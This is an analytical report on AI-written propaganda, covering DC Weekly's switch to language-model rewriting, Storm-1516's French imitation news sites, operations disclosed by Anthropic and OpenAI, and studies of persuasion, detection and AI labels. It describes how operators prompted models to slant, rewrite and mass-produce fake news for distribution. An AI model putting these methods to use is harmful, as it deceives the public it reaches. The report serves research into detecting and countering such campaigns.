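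In another respect, the survey probably overstates what propaganda achieves, because it showed the article to people who had just passed an attention check. The 19.1-point gain applies to those who read an article. If 1% of the target population read one, agreement across that population would rise by about 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that the reach of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more for mass persuasion. Getting many people to talk to an AI is even harder than getting them to read an article, since participants in their study typically spent 14 minutes in conversation.

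Sceptics make a broader version of this argument. *Misinformation reloaded?* argues that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made misinformation are overblown. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted on the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Stafford doubts that the effort of writing ever held propaganda back. He expected more harm from AI-generated identities and communities than from persuasive text.

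## AI-written text in real influence operations since 2023

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper. A campaign would need fewer paid writers, and those writers would not have to be fluent in their readers' language. It could publish many versions of the same story and spend the savings on the fake accounts and websites that distribute them. Operations exposed since 2023 match much of this prediction. Their output has risen and some of their language has improved, but they have still struggled to find an audience. Hardly anyone has measured whether they changed people's minds.

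### DC Weekly's switch from copying to rewriting

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional and most of its articles were filler, which made the site look genuine enough to carry more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim on social media.

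The operators changed how they produced the filler partway through, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. For *Generative propaganda*, published in 2025, researchers at Clemson and the University of Zurich collected nearly everything the site had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and put their own site's name in place of the original's. From that day the wording was new, but the articles kept the facts, quotations and pictures of a source published the same day. One of the first carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. (Models often misreport their own version, so the operators may have used a later one.)

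In some articles, the model also left notes that revealed its instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. Other notes showed that it had scored source articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to rewrite.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left out the two months just before the switch because the operators had slowed down sharply then, and including those months would have exaggerated the rise.

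The increase is more likely to have come from the wider choice of source material the model gave the operators than from easier writing, since copying an article takes even less effort than getting a model to rewrite it. When they copied articles, they could use only those that already had the slant they wanted, and they relied on a few outlets for them. With a model, they could translate Russian state media or add the slant to a mainstream report. After the switch, they drew largely on Fox News and Russian state outlets.

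The researchers also report that the site's topics became more diverse. They used a statistical method that groups words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article keeps to a single topic and rises as it divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from articles split 92% to 8% between two topics to articles split 83% to 17%.

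The researchers call this "almost twice" the earlier figure, but it is an increase of 55%. They averaged the entropy of individual articles, so the rise means that a typical article mixed more topics, which isn't quite the same as the site covering a wider range. A site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero.

A separate test gives better evidence that the site's coverage changed. The researchers used a classifier to score how strongly articles from June and October 2023 concerned particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Guns and crime still featured more in October after the researchers adjusted for discussion of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked on 7 October. They could not tell whether the operators wanted this shift or it was a by-product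 of using AI.

### Whether the rewritten articles still persuaded

To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers largely repeated Goldstein and colleagues' survey with DC Weekly's articles. They randomly selected ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and agreed on each article's main claim. They surveyed US adults through the online platform Prolific and analysed 880 responses.

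Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI rewrites, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the site about equally credible either way, with a difference of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a large change in credibility is unlikely but a small one is possible. The switch also did not make people less willing to share the articles.

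This is a weaker test of AI writing than it may seem. The operators had not written the earlier articles, so the survey compared AI rewrites with the work of established outlets. The AI also reworded finished news reports, keeping their facts and quotations, which is easier than writing whole articles from a short prompt, as GPT-3 did in the 2021 experiment.

The wording of the question may also have encouraged agreement. The researchers asked how far respondents agreed "with the author of the piece" that the claim was true, which reminds people of the author's view. As in the 2021 survey, this matters less for the comparison between the two sets of articles.

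The rise in output was measured at one site that switched once, so it could also reflect another change that September, such as hiring more staff. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### The operations disclosed in 2026

After DC Weekly was exposed, the people behind it soon set up similar sites that posed as news outlets from other US cities. The yacht story was one of many from a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516, which was still producing new stories in late 2026.

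Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, analysed 2,646 French articles that the campaign published on 84 imitation news sites between December 2024 and December 2025. On 50 of the sites, they found text that did not belong in the articles, such as the model's comments on its instructions or stray English phrases. They searched for these slips with another language model, so their count of 238 affected articles (9% of the total) is probably not exact. One article included a ten-point checklist, written by the model, confirming that the text condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents and was positive about Vladimir Putin.

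The French articles were less varied than Goldstein and colleagues' prediction would suggest. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a set of human-written French press articles on similar subjects. They were also vaguer and more negative than the press articles, and their sentences contained quotations only about a third as often. The operators evidently wanted volume and did little checking.

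AI companies can observe such operations directly because the operators type their plans and drafts into the companies' products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described nine influence operations that had used its Claude models. One closely matched what Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen, although Anthropic traced it to a French advertising agency and found no evidence that a government directed it. The agency ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

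Operators who already had an outlet did better. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce material that a local FM station broadcast every day. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to draft and edit news. One of their Telegram posts had only about 2,000 views, but other text went out on air.

OpenAI disclosed an Iranian and a Russian influence operation in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mainly about the war between the US and Iran, and to pitch them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. How many people read the articles is unknown,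 and the operation's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

This case is the best evidence that propagandists no longer need fluent writers. Darren Linvill of Clemson, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. The real propaganda in the 2021 experiment still contained typos and grammatical errors. However, one of the outlets was the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's approval.

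The Russian operation reached further but relied less on AI-written text. Its operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, and most of its published work came from local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had not caused. They also made forgeries, including an audio clip that led the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to cut off water to La Paz.

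OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. The table shows five of Anthropic's ratings and the two OpenAI ratings reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

| Operation | Disclosed by | What carried the content | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Its own sites and fake accounts | 2 |
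| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Anthropic | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Channels on three social media platforms | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
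| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI | About a dozen independent outlets | 4 |
| Russian fake think tank | OpenAI | News outlets and social media, with official denials | 5 |

The operations with the highest ratings got their content into outlets that already had an audience. This is partly by definition, because the scale gives higher ratings to operations whose content spreads beyond its original community. But it also fits what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in May 2024. According to LAist, he thought AI helped propagandists produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

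These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose notable ones, and it shut down several operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings may partly reflect the shutdowns. The companies also see only the people who use their products. Icard and colleagues' tests suggest that the French articles came mostly from Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download and run without Meta seeing the output.

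### More content and changed opinions

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes AI's effect on the production of propaganda from the propaganda's effect on public opinion. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence what the public thinks remains an open question.

Nearly all the evidence from real operations concerns production or reach. The DC Weekly survey measured opinion, but its participants were paid to read the articles. The companies' ratings don't measure opinion. Bolivia's denial shows that officials worried about a false claim, and perhaps that many people had heard it, but not how many believed it.

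Some researchers think propaganda should be judged by whether it changes what people talk about, rather than what they believe. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren argued in an interview that this is Storm-1516's aim (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). They had tracked 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Each contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's jewellery. They counted the posts on X that contained both his name and that word to estimate each story's share of the conversation about him. In the week after a story appeared, these posts made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

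Linvill said that this can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may assume that people believe what they discuss. If he is right, a survey of readers' agreement like Goldstein and colleagues' misses part of what propaganda achieves. However, the 8% includes any post that mocked or denied a story, since it would contain the same words. The result is also weak evidence about AI-written text, because the operators spread these stories through social media influencers, while sites such as DC Weekly used most of their AI-written articles as a backdrop.

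### Tracing the accounts and labelling the text

Goldstein and colleagues proposed research on better ways to detect the accounts and websites that deliver propaganda. Such methods work whether a person or a model wrote the text. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news sites through their shared hosting and found that they had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Citizen Lab had traced Endless Mayfly in a similar way years earlier, before AI-written propaganda was a practical concern.

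Operators' use of AI has also given investigators new evidence. The notes left in DC Weekly's articles revealed its methods, and Linvill said that the Russian operators' use of ChatGPT to save themselves work had helped OpenAI catch them. But an AI company can ban people only from its own products, and operators can replace an exposed website, as those behind DC Weekly did.

Goldstein and colleagues also suggested studying whether labels on AI-generated content change how people respond to it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert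 had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Their support rose 0.11 points more than that of people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less than that of people who thought a human expert had written the message (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was significant, but among older participants, messages labeled as AI-written were less persuasive than those labeled as human-written. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

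The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most, because human writing would normally appear without one. Its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. The largest reduction within that interval is less than a fifth of the average gain.

The result may not carry over to propaganda. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views and corrected any factual errors in the messages. Their label also described the model as an expert, which may have offset some distrust of AI. Covert propagandists have no reason to label their own text, so a platform would first have to identify it. A platform that had traced an article to Iran or Russia could also name that country in the label, but Gallegos and colleagues did not test a label that named a foreign state as the source.
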